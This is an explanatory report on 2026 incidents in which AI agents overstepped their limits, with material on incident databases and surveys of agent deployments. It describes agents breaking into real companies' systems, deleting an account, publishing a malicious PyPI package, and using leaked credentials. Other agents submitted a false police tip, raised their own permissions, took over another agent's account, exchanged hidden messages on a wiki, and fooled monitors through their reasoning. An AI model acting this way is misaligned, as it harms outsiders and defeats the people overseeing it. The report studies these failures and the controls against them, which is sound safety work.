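Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. Four days later, OpenAI established that its own agents had probably carried it out, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026). A nonprofit group has since sued OpenAI over the break-in, according to The Pulse of NH's *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder*. OpenAI says the lawsuit has no merit.

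Outsiders also exposed another OpenAI case. Infosecurity Magazine reports that on 4 September, a group called Nightingale Collective described about 18,000 posts that agents had left on a little-known German wiki. The agents were supposed to be doing web research but used the wiki to exchange messages. OpenAI confirmed the incident.

### Deliberate internet access at the AI Security Institute

The UK AI Security Institute deliberately gave Claude Mythos 5 live internet access in its own cybersecurity tests, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). On 4 August, the institute reported that the model had taken 19 unauthorised actions in these tests, spread across 10 of 122 runs (about 8% of runs). With so few runs, the true rate could plausibly be from 4% to 15%.

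No hole in a sandbox can explain these actions, because the institute had opened the connection itself.

Another case, involving the portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, dates from June but became public only in September.

### Four break-ins during Anthropic's tests

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own evaluation runs. By 24 July it had found break-ins at three organisations. All happened during capture-the-flag exercises, in which an agent has to break into a fictional company's machine and retrieve a secret.

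The prompt told the agents that they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration in the environment, which the testing company Irregular had built, left access open. The prompt also didn't limit where the agents could look for the secret, so they had no stated or enforced boundary.

In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 mistook a real company for a fictional one with almost the same name and obtained several hundred rows of live data. In the run that Anthropic studied most closely, it also deleted a user's account.

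Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public library of Python software. PyPI removed the package within an hour, but by then 15 outside systems had run it. Anthropic thinks all 15 belonged to security companies checking new packages for malware. One of them leaked its credentials, which the agent used to get into that company's live database.

The third model, an unreleased research model, lost its target when the test machine shut down after 24 hours. While looking for the secret elsewhere, it broke into an unrelated company's application. It stopped after recognising that the company was real.

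In August, Anthropic found a fourth case, from January. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had accidentally cut itself off from its target. It tried eight times to abandon the task, but the command to do so didn't work. It then broke into an outsider's machine and read one person's private information. Staff found a set of transcripts from runs with internet access, which had been overlooked in the July review, only while gathering material for METR.

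### A search of 481 million transcripts

Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts. A first scan flagged 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access, such as public web addresses. A Claude model reviewed those and found the four known incidents and no others of similar or greater severity.

This makes a large number of undiscovered break-ins less likely, but Anthropic gives no miss rate for the search. Finding four known cases is a weak test because a search that catches only half of such cases would still find all four about 6% of the time, and Anthropic already knew what these four looked like. Models that judge execution records can also miss most of the defects that people find.

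The July figures cover six of 141,006 runs, or about one in 23,500, compared with one in 12 at the AI Security Institute. Most of the difference probably comes from what each organisation counted. The institute had given its agents internet access and counted every unsanctioned action, while Anthropic counted only break-ins. Many of Anthropic's agents may also never have found a way to reach outside systems, so the lower figure doesn't show how an agent behaves once it can.

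### From misconfiguration to biased reasoning

On 30 July, Anthropic described its three incidents as closer to an operational failure than to a fault in the models. It argued that the agents had treated real systems as part of the exercise because the prompt had told them they were offline. The company was also somewhat reassured that the research model, the newest of the three, had stopped by itself.

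By 31 August, Anthropic was also blaming the models' behaviour. Its full assessment of 9 September identified biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence selectively to justify what it is doing, and recklessness, in which it keeps pursuing a task even when this could do harm. Anthropic also admitted that what the models had written did not justify its strong claims about what they believed.

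Researchers took the tool results that Mythos 5 had received during its run and showed them one at a time to fresh copies of the model. The copies judged that 79% came from real systems. During the run, the model had clearly labelled such evidence as real in only about 1% of its actions. This difference is part of the evidence that its reasoning was biased.

That gap overstates the bias. The fresh copies saw each result without the surrounding context, while the model in the test had read a prompt saying it was offline. A careful person with the same false information would also have discounted some signs that the internet was real.

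A second experiment avoids this problem. The researchers returned to the point where Mythos 5 was about to commit to its plan, added evidence that the systems were real, and let the model continue. In 88% of reruns, it wrote that the target might be real, compared with about 11% without the added evidence. But it went ahead in roughly 45% of reruns with or without the evidence. This is good evidence of recklessness, since the model acknowledged possible harm more often without becoming more cautious. However, an explicit statement that the computer was live on the public internet did stop it from publishing the package by its original route.

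Opus 4.7 wrote that the company was real but assumed that the organisers had arranged for the company to take part. When researchers added a record showing that the company had existed for years, the model still acted against it about two thirds of the time. A notice on the company's system forbidding access lowered this to 23%, and most of those cases were harmless reading. A direct note from the operator lowered it to zero. The model could respect a limit on its authority but hardly ever checked for one.

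The research model's decision to stop was weaker evidence than it had seemed in July. When researchers reran the end of its attack for up to ten more actions, it stopped in only 5.5% of cases. When the instructions offered a penalty-free way to end an impossible task, however, it always quit within four turns of finding that its target was gone.

Anthropic also examined internal activations for signs that the models doubted what they were writing, but considers the results inconclusive. All the reruns start from a record full of the agent's earlier actions, so they may partly measure a tendency to continue what is already under way.

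### Forms, fees and a false police tip

The next disclosure, on 9 October, concerned less serious behaviour in more ordinary work. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) described agents that ran commands on an outside server, submitted sensitive forms, and got around restrictions on data and limits on their own web tool. Some of the websites involved belonged to US federal, state or local government agencies.

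Claude Mythos Preview was working on a scientific task when a university's public analysis tool returned an error. The model exploited a flaw in the university's server and finished its calculations there, according to Search Engine Journal. An unreleased model submitted a real government form after the practice copy failed to load or the model accidentally closed it. Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted forms despite instructions to leave them unsent, because it expected another confirmation page. While a company researcher was using Mythos 5 for their own work, the model got data from a state agency without paying the usual fee.

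The police tip came from an automated test in which Haiku 4.5 made up example tasks for randomly chosen web pages and carried them out. One page asked for information about an unsolved murder in Philadelphia. The agent wrote that it remembered seeing someone who matched the description near a street named on the page, although the page didn't describe a suspect. It left the name and contact fields blank and submitted the form.

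The model's instructions prohibited logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, buying things and submitting anything destructive, but they didn't mention forms in general, so they failed to cover a harmful action. Search Engine Journal reports Anthropic's view that the model seemed to be producing example text rather than trying to deceive anyone. The police would have received the same false statement either way.

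Anthropic says that all these cases had minimal real-world effects. In Philadelphia, this was because the police website classified the tip as spam and never forwarded it to investigators. Anthropic's own controls had not stopped the submission.

### How long discovery took

| Case | Agent acted | Developer found out | Affected party learned of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents at Hugging Face | 11–13 July | 20 July | Disclosed it itself on 16 July |
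| Medicare portal | June | – | Public in September |
| Three organisations, Anthropic | From April | 24 July | Anthropic sent notices on 27 July |
| Early Claude Opus 4.6 | January | August | By 9 September |
| False tip to Philadelphia police | 18 July | 28 September | 7 October |

Anthropic took 72 days to detect the police tip and another nine to tell the police. The department called the delay "unacceptable", according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic under fire as AI model submits false homicide tip*. ITmedia's *「警察に虚偽情報を送信」 Claudeが“軽微な違反”をやりたい放題* gives the notification date as 8 October, but according to the police, that was the day they met with Anthropic.

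Victims didn't reliably shorten the delay before an incident was discovered. Hugging Face noticed the attack on its systems, but neither of the two organisations that Anthropic had made contact with by 30 July had detected the break-in. The shop owner could also miss a break-in if somebody else's test agent entered her order system and left everything working.

A duty to report incidents quickly would have shortened only part of these delays. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* points out that such duties begin when a company knows about an incident. In the Philadelphia case, a reporting duty would have affected nine of the 81 days. The rest depended on how soon Anthropic searched its records.

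### Faulty tests or a warning about deployed agents

The Next Web considers the break-ins at Anthropic a problem with the supply of evaluations rather than four separate model failures. There is a strong case for this reading. One company had built all four environments, the prompts contained false information, and the agents had instructions to break into something. In three of the four cases, the intended target was unreachable or the agent had failed to get what it needed from it.

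The agents also ran without safeguards that Anthropic includes in its released products. OpenAI's agents lacked such safeguards at Hugging Face too, according to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026).

Anthropic later ran its product safeguards on the records of the first three incidents. Its cyber classifiers flagged more than 40% of the turns in each record, and a single flag is enough to end a session. A customer would therefore have found it very hard to carry out these attacks with the released product.

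But the cyber classifiers were well suited to these cases because the agents were openly doing a hacking exercise. The block rates of Claude Code's auto mode are a better indication of what would happen in ordinary work. It would have blocked 66% of Mythos 5's actions and 55% of Opus 4.7's, but only 7% of the research model's. In limited reruns, Opus 4.7 usually gave up its attack after a block, while Mythos 5 often tried something similar and was blocked again.

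On the opposing reading, the tests revealed what deployed agents would do wherever enforcement is weak. The AI Security Institute's runs support this reading because the institute had intended its agents to be online. The Hugging Face attack also supports it because the agents broke through a sandbox instead of finding an open connection.

The October cases are more direct evidence because most of them did not involve hacking exercises. The university's server was an obstacle in a scientific task, and the state agency's fee was one in a researcher's own work. In production, the agent that deleted PocketOS's database was also doing only a routine task. In simulated coding jobs that an agent couldn't finish inside its sandbox, Claude Sonnet 4.6 tried to get out in 70% of runs.

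Faulty test set-ups explain how Anthropic's agents could reach strangers' systems, but they don't explain why Opus 4.7 continued after writing that the company was real. The second reading is well supported for smaller oversteps, such as using an unrelated credential or avoiding a fee. For long attacks on strangers, the evidence comes from tests that asked the agent to attack something, so it is a much weaker guide to how an agent that handles refunds would behave. The university case falls in between, since the agent exploited a stranger's server without being told to hack.

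These incidents don't show how often deployed agents behave this way. Search Engine Journal notes that the October report covers only Anthropic's models and doesn't measure how common the behaviour is elsewhere. Many of the report's cases also began with unclear or impossible tasks, and nobody has counted how often customers give agents such tasks.

### What the laboratories changed

Anthropic stopped its cybersecurity evaluations on 23 July, the day it found signs of internet access. It resumed them after adding a classifier that monitors for attempts to leave the test environment or for unexpected internet access. If the classifier detects either, it blocks the action before the harness executes it, ends the run and alerts a person.

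For several weeks, the company also paused riskier parts of its reinforcement learning, which trains models by rewarding them for completing tasks. Most of this training had resumed by 31 August. OpenAI paused reinforcement learning aimed at deployment for two weeks, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

In October, Anthropic cut live internet access for all its internal evaluations. It had previously done so only for cybersecurity and some other high-risk evaluations. Access will stay off until the company has confirmed that its controls reliably catch such behaviour. It has also dropped some public evaluations and moved others offline. The October report includes no changes to web access in products that customers use.

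Anthropic now also requires outside testers who run its unreleased models with weaker safeguards to verify before each evaluation that the sandbox is closed, check that the task can be solved, and monitor runs as they happen. They must state in every prompt what the agent may and may not touch. They should phrase these limits as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", rather than as claims about the environment, which may be false.

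An experiment with Mythos 5 shows why written limits need to be backed by software. At points close to the model's harmful actions, researchers reminded it that only the systems named in the task were in scope. The model stopped in 90% of reruns when the reminder was the last thing in the context, but in 40% when three of its own turns followed the reminder. The original runs lasted between 10 and 34 hours, so the model could easily have taken more than a thousand actions between reading a limit in the opening prompt and needing to apply it.

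When Anthropic tested its new blocking tools on records of the summer's incidents, the tools caught them. They also blocked every case reported in October. These results show that the tools recognise the problems they were built for, but not how many new kinds of problem they would miss, and Anthropic reports no figure for that.

Monitors that read finished records did less well. One of them flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions, because the model's written reasoning led it to conclude that nothing was real. It flagged about half when the reasoning was removed. The designers of auto mode had already kept the agent's explanations away from its classifier for a similar reason. But removing the reasoning can also make a monitor miss harm. The same monitor caught the research model's break-in only because the model had written about the harm it had done.

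Training on faulty tasks that reward cheating may be part of the cause. Anthropic trained a version of Claude Opus 4.8 on such tasks, then placed it in a simulation of the Hugging Face attack. That version carried out the attack in 38% of runs, while none of eight released models did. This supports removing such tasks from training, though it doesn't establish that they caused the real incidents.

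Anthropic had also left some training on respecting boundaries out of Mythos 5. It worried that this training made the model lazy, and employees found the version without it much more usable. The company now calls the decision a mistake. On a ten-point scale of biased reasoning, where lower is better, the released Mythos 5 scored 4.1 and a comparison version with more of this training scored 2.8.

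Newer models do better than Mythos 5, but not clearly better than some older ones. In a simulation of a broken capture-the-flag exercise, Mythos 5 did something severely harmful in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for Opus 5, 33% for Mythos 5.1 and 21% for the older Opus 4.6. The two newest models acted harmfully only after writing, correctly, that their surroundings were simulated, so their behaviour on real systems remains uncertain.

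Anthropic has since raised its official estimate of the risk from misaligned models, citing the incidents in its cybersecurity tests. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the company raised the estimate to reflect uncertainty, though it still thinks its arguments probably support a rating of "very low". Nearly all the evidence on its models' motives and its new controls comes from Anthropic itself. The company has agreed to give METR access to transcripts and employees for an outside check, initially for eight weeks with an option to extend.

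## Incident collections and surveys

To find out how often agents fail in ordinary use, people turn to collections of publicly reported incidents or to surveys of companies that use agents, because case reports and laboratory test records don't show this.

The number of cases in a collection is the product of four quantities:

reported cases = runs × failure rate × share noticed × share published

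Suppose the agents of many small shops pay a million refunds a month and get one in 1,000 wrong. The owners notice a tenth of those 1,000 mistakes, and one in 100 of those owners writes about it publicly. An incident collection then gains one case a month. If a popular post makes owners five times as likely to write about their mistakes, the collection gains five cases a month, although the agents make no more mistakes than before.

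### The Carnegie Mellon taxonomy

Wang, Zhu and colleagues of Carnegie Mellon University drew their 695 incidents from two public repositories, the AI Incident Database and AIAAIC. Together these held 3,754 records, each with a summary and links to press reports. The researchers searched for the names of 98 agent products, for a tag marking agentic systems, and for "agent" or "bot" in the title. Removing duplicates left 950 candidates. They excluded 135 because no deployed agent was involved, 52 because nothing had gone wrong, and 68 because the harm didn't arise between an agent and the people using or encountering it.

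In a random sample of 280 records that the search had passed over, 23 qualified for the collection. If that share holds for all 2,775 such records, the search missed about 230 incidents, and the collection contains roughly three quarters of those it was meant to cover. None of the 23 needed a new category, so the omissions affect the counts more than the categories.

The repositories have gaps too. One had 20 incidents with "agent" in the title and the other had 16, but only six appeared in both. Ecologists estimate the size of an animal population from how many animals they catch twice. The same calculation gives 20 × 16 / 6, or about 53 incidents, compared with the 30 found in the two repositories combined. This estimate is very rough. Both repositories depend on the news, which makes it too low, but they may also give the same incident different titles, which would make it too high. It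 also covers only publicly reported incidents.

Many of the 695 cases don't involve a language model that calls tools. They include a Bing chatbot that declared its love for a journalist, an Alexa speaker that played loud music at 2 am, and a fatal crash with Tesla's Autopilot. The researchers date their snapshot of the repositories to 17 June 2026, but they also cite the Melbourne gym booking from August, so they must have added at least one case later.

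Two of the researchers described what had gone wrong in 200 incidents, grouped similar descriptions, and revised the definitions over more than 16 rounds. This produced 12 failure modes in three stages. They then coded 139 incidents separately. Their agreement on the failure modes ranged from 0.74, for behavioural drift, to 0.93, where 1 is perfect. Their agreement on the level of autonomy was 0.95. As with MAST, people new to the definitions might agree less.

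Autonomy was low in 453 incidents, meaning a person took part in each contribution the AI made. It was high in the other 242, where the agent led the work and the person delegated, approved or watched. One incident can have several failure modes, so the counts below add up to more than 695.

| Failure mode | Low autonomy (453 incidents) | High autonomy (242 incidents) |
|---|---|---|
| **During the interaction** | | |
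| Unclear agent role | 63 | 25 |
| Unclear source of information | 184 | 40 |
| Limited visibility | 19 | 19 |
| Insufficient control | 45 | 36 |
| Boundary violation | 170 | 91 |
| **When something goes wrong** | | |
| Failure goes undetected | 114 | 38 |
| No timely intervention | 6 | 54 |
| Failed stop or handover to a person | 25 | 17 |
| No effective repair | 22 | 20 |
| **Over time** | | |
| Behavioural drift | 43 | 13 |
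| Overextended authority | 16 | 28 |
| Unhealthy dependency | 49 | 5 |

Boundary violation is the most frequent mode, with 261 cases, and appears in about 38% of incidents at both levels of autonomy. The two levels differ most in "no timely intervention", where people can see the failure but have no real chance to stop it. This mode appears in 22% of the high-autonomy incidents and 1% of the others.

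### How autonomy changes a failure

All 12 modes occur at both low and high autonomy, but they take different forms. In a boundary violation at low autonomy, a student asked an image tool to make her portrait look more professional, and it lightened her skin and gave her blue eyes, but she could discard the picture. In one at high autonomy, a journalist asked OpenAI's Operator to find cheap eggs, and it bought a dozen with his card for about $31.

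Undetected errors also spread further. The consultancy Deloitte gave the Australian government a report containing invented references, which an outside academic spotted after publication. In a high-autonomy case, an agent from Lovable wrote a login check that blocked authorized users and admitted unauthorized ones. More than 170 applications went live with this fault, and one exposed 18,697 user records.

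Mistakes are harder to repair when an AI system acts, because repair means reversing an action instead of correcting a statement. Microsoft's Copilot falsely accused a German journalist of having committed crimes he had reported on. This could be corrected, although the correction lasted only three days. Google's coding agent Antigravity deleted a user's whole drive while clearing one project's temporary files. Its command bypassed the recycle bin, and most attempts at recovery failed.

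Wang, Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that they found every mode at both levels of autonomy partly because they derived the modes mainly from low-autonomy cases and defined them broadly. The effects of autonomy are also hard to separate from those of time, since the incidents run from 2016 to 2026 and most high-autonomy cases are recent. The two levels are coarse as well. A case counts as high autonomy whether the owner approves the agent's plan before it starts or reads a summary afterwards, although only prior approval can stop a bad plan from being carried out.

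The researchers argue that lowering an agent's autonomy changes how a deployment fails but not whether it fails. The incidents support the first half of this claim but can't support the second, because a type of failure that occurs at both levels of autonomy may still be a hundred times rarer at one of them. If the shop owner confirms every refund, she may still approve a bad one, but the collection gives no reason to think she would lose as much money as if the agent paid refunds overnight.

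The paper states that its counts should not be read as prevalence. Its totals of 453 incidents at low autonomy and 242 at high autonomy don't show which is more dangerous, because nobody has published the ratio of low-autonomy conversations to high-autonomy runs. If that ratio were 99 to 1, the rate of reported incidents would be about 53 times higher at high autonomy. With equal numbers of each, the rate would be almost twice as high at low autonomy.

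### An observatory for posts on X

Newspapers don't report most agent failures, so the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a London research organisation, looks for them on the social network X, where users post screenshots of what their AI systems have done. The UK AI Security Institute funded the prototype of this search, which Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs (2026) describe in *Scheming in the wild*.

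Scheming here means the covert pursuit of goals that differ from what users or developers want. "Scheming-related" behaviour, which may involve only the secrecy or only the differing goals, is also counted. An agent that openly ignores an instruction therefore qualifies.

1. A search collected 3,391,950 posts from 12 October 2025 to 12 March 2026. Each mentioned AI, contained a word suggesting misbehaviour or alarm, and included an image or a link to a conversation.
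2. A cheap language model removed posts that were clearly irrelevant, which left 183,420. Its instructions were to keep doubtful ones.
3. Claude Opus 4.6 scored each remaining post from 0 to 9 for the strength of its evidence, and 895 posts scored at least 5.
4. The researchers merged reports of the same event, which left 698 incidents.

Many of the 183,420 posts that the paper's summary calls "transcripts" were jokes, vague complaints or ordinary errors that had passed a lenient filter. Of the 698 incidents, 516 scored 5, a borderline score that can mean partial evidence, a minor action or doubts about credibility. None scored 9, and only one scored 8. In that case, a volunteer maintainer of the software library matplotlib rejected a change an agent had proposed, and the agent published a blog post attacking him.

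In several cases, agents got around a limit instead of merely ignoring an instruction. A Gemini agent edited a project's automation file to raise its own permission from read to write. A limit isn't really enforced if the agent can change the setting that imposes it. Another agent lost its access to the chat service Discord and took over a second agent's account to continue posting.

Most of the harm was small or reversible, but an agent managing a cryptocurrency fund sent about $270,000 worth of tokens to a stranger who had asked for a tiny fraction of that. Shaffer Shane and colleagues note that simple mistakes may explain the worst cases better than scheming does. The fund's agent, for example, seems to have fallen for a manipulative request.

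Two people rated 52 posts to check the scoring. Their agreement with each other was 0.70, and Opus 4.6's agreement with their joint rating was 0.77. This suggests the model judges a post about as well as a person does. But the researchers had picked the 52 posts to include good examples, while fewer than one in 200 of the posts Opus scored in practice counted as an incident. A test with 52 posts can't detect an error rate as small as 0.2%, but if the model wrongly passed that share of the irrelevant posts, it would add about 365 false reports to the 895.

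### Whether incidents really rose fivefold

The observatory counted 65 incidents in its first 32 days and 319 in its last 32, a 4.9-fold rise. Over the same period, posts that passed the first filter rose 1.7-fold, from 31,159 to 53,449, and negative posts about AI in general rose 1.3-fold. Shaffer Shane and colleagues use the two smaller increases as a baseline for how much more people were talking about the subject.

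The share of posts about AI misbehaviour that had good evidence roughly tripled, from 0.2% to 0.6%, so an increase in posting about AI misbehaviour in general is unlikely to explain the rise. The rise is also far too large to be chance.

But a reporting effect can change the kind of post as well as the number. Users may have learned that a screenshot of an agent's log attracts attention. Many may also have moved from chatbots to coding agents, whose logs show exactly which command the agent ran. Either change would produce more posts that score 5, even if no agent behaved worse.

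Under the formula at the start of this section, the count would rise fivefold with no change in the failure rate if people ran twice as many agents and became two and a half times as likely to post clear evidence of a failure. Both assumptions are plausible for these months, when OpenClaw and several new coding models came out. The researchers acknowledge that wider use or changed reporting could explain the rise, and that they lack the total number of interactions needed to estimate how prone models are to such behaviour.

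Later figures don't continue the steep climb. OECD's *Record Surge in AI Loss of Control Incidents Raises Safety Concerns* (2026), an AI-generated summary of press coverage, gives over 300 incidents for July, which is nearly double June's number but about the same as the 319 in the 32 days to 12 March. If the observatory's method stayed the same, the count must have dropped by nearly half between early March and June before it recovered.

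The OECD summary also reports that the observatory saw deception and misalignment getting worse. Severity could rise even if total cases stayed flat, and it would matter more to an owner than the number of minor cases. Reporting could also affect the apparent severity, because people most want to share severe cases. Hugging Face disclosed the attack by OpenAI's agents also in July, and the publicity may have prompted users to post their own cases.

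A better test would follow one unchanged version of an agent. If its supplier published the number of sessions each month, the observatory could calculate incidents per million sessions. That would remove the effects of growing use and new models. To also remove the effect of changed reporting, someone would have to examine a random sample of sessions, whether or not users had complained.

### What incident collections leave out

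Eastern Eye (2026) reports that the observatory has recorded more than 1,600 incidents in 2026, most of them posted by software developers. The observatory thinks the true number is higher, because a case counts only if someone notices it, recognises that it matters and posts it on X. A developer at a bank, for example, may not be allowed to publish a log, and a shop owner may not have an account on X. The observatory is very likely right, even though some recorded cases may be false.

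Incident collections omit failures that nobody notices. In the supervision study by Li and colleagues, for example, most participants missed the attack and would have had nothing to report. Collections therefore contain many reports of deleted databases and few of wrong prices, although wrong prices may cost more in total.

News-based collections have a different bias, because technical failures that injure nobody rarely make the news. Shaffer Shane and colleagues found that the AI Incident Database contained only a small fraction of the incidents they had identified for the same months. Famous cases, however, often appear in several collections. The outage involving Amazon's Kiro, the deleted OpenClaw inbox and the attack on the matplotlib maintainer are in both the observatory's data and the Carnegie Mellon corpus, so adding the two collections together would count them twice.

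When a collection reduces incidents to a count, it can also hide disputes about their causes. Both papers attribute the 13-hour outage to Kiro, for example, while Amazon blames misconfigured access controls.

*AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026) reports that the AI Incident Database added 148 incidents from May through July. The database numbers incidents when its editors add them, so a month with many additions may include a backlog of older cases. Plotting a trend therefore requires the dates of the events, and the counts for the most recent months will look too low until the editors add late entries.

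More consistent classification would make cases easier to compare. MIT's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) describes a pilot that compared how eight language models and expert reviewers classified the database's reports. But a classifier can't recover details that the published report leaves out, such as a permission setting or the number of runs.

### How companies use agents

Surveys can reach companies whose agents have never made the news. For *Measuring Agents in Production*, Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025) interviewed 20 teams and surveyed 306 people who build agents, between April and November 2025. Their main results come from the interviews and 86 survey responses about agents in production or pilot use.

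About 68% of these agents take at most about ten steps before a person intervenes, and 47% take fewer than five. Sixteen of the 20 interviewed teams fix the sequence of tasks in advance, as in the plan-then-execute designs. For example, one agent that prepares insurance approval requests always checks the patient's coverage, then medical necessity, then the risks. Only one team lets its agent explore freely, and it does so in a sandbox.

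An agent limited to a few steps can still be risky. The shop's agent needs only three tool calls to refund a kettle, so a limit of five wouldn't stop it from paying a stranger. The other precautions that teams described are better evidence of caution. Some agents can only read data, such as one that writes reports on technical faults and leaves engineers to decide what to change. Others reach live systems only through software that restricts what they can do, or have the same permissions as the employee they work for. About half of the agents serve a company's own staff, who can more easily catch a mistake.

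Teams mostly rely on people to judge whether the agent's work is right.

| Method of evaluation | Share of the 31 teams that answered |
|---|---|
| People check the output | 74% |
| A language model judges it | 52% |
| Fixed rules check it | 42% |

The paper's abstract states that 74% depend "primarily" on human evaluation, but respondents could choose several methods, so the figure is only the share that use it at all. Of the 20 teams interviewed, 15 had no benchmark and instead compared versions of the agent in live use or relied on feedback from users and experts. The other five had built their own benchmarks, mostly from old support tickets, logs and test cases.

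One reason is that teams may learn the right answer late. The insurance team discovers some errors only when a payment fails or a patient's approval takes too long. Another reason is that each customer's tools and rules differ, so a test built for one customer may not suit another. Some teams also keep an old model running beside a new one, because their instructions and tests fit the old model's behavior and an upgrade can break the agent.

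When asked for their main challenge, 38% of respondents chose technical performance, which includes reliability, while 17% chose compliance and 3% chose governance. Interviewed teams also prioritized correct output over security and often treated read-only access as sufficient protection. Read-only access protects against unwanted changes, but an agent may still reveal what it reads to the wrong person, and 69% of the agents retrieve confidential data.

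The study asked teams what they do and what worries them, not how many of their agents' tasks went wrong, so these answers don't give a failure rate. Most teams would have struggled to provide one, since they have no benchmark and depend on reviewers who may miss errors.

The percentages are also imprecise. Only 60 people answered the question about steps, so even with a random sample the true share could be anywhere from 56% to 79%. For human evaluation, the range is 57% to 86%. The sample wasn't random, because Pan and colleagues recruited teams through their own contacts and through events for people who build agents. They also studied only agents that had reached users, which leaves out projects that companies abandoned because the agent was too unreliable.

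The survey closed in October 2025, before Claude Code and other coding products replaced many approval prompts with classifiers, so the share of agents that stop for a person within ten steps may have fallen since. The researchers advise against reading their results as fixed estimates of how common a practice is. The interviews are less dated because they explain why teams limit their agents' autonomy. The reasons include difficult tasks, unpredictable planning and the lack of a quick way to verify results.

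### What an incident report would have to include

According to Wang, Zhu and colleagues, neither repository records how autonomously the agent was running, how many actions it took after the last human input, whether there was an approval step, whether anyone could undo the result, or who was harmed. These facts would show which safeguards were missing. To calculate a failure rate, researchers would also need to know how many similar runs went well and how likely someone was to notice a failure.

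Suppose the shop's agent refunds the same £38 kettle twice. A useful report would contain the following.

| Field | Entry for the shop | Use |
|---|---|---|
| Similar runs in the same period, including uneventful ones | 400,000 refunds by this agent in September, across all shops | Turns a count into a rate |
| How people found the failures, and what share this method finds | Comparison with the payment company's records, which finds about 60% of duplicates | Corrects for unnoticed failures |
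| Model, harness and instructions | Exact versions of all three | Keeps different agents apart |
| Permissions and enforced limits | Refunds on existing orders, up to £50 each | Shows which limits failed or were absent |
| Actions since a person last took part, and any approval step | Four actions, no approval | Measures autonomy |
| Harm, who bore it and whether it was reversible | £38, borne by the owner, recoverable only if the customer agrees | Separates minor failures from serious ones |
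| Dates of the action, its discovery and its publication | 3, 9 and 30 September | Gives the detection lag and puts the failure in the right month |

If the supplier found 12 duplicate refunds that month, the observed rate would be 12 in 400,000, or 3 per 100,000. Since its method finds only 60% of duplicates, the true rate would be about 5 per 100,000. An owner who pays 2,000 refunds a year could expect one duplicate every ten years, if her shop resembles the others.

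Whoever reports the incident could provide most of these fields, but the first two usually require the supplier's help. Suppliers that process an agent's tool calls can already count them, and they could estimate the share of failures they miss by examining a random sample of runs. Shaffer Shane and colleagues recommend combining public reports with such internal data. They built the observatory on public posts partly because cooperation with AI companies can face legal or commercial obstacles.
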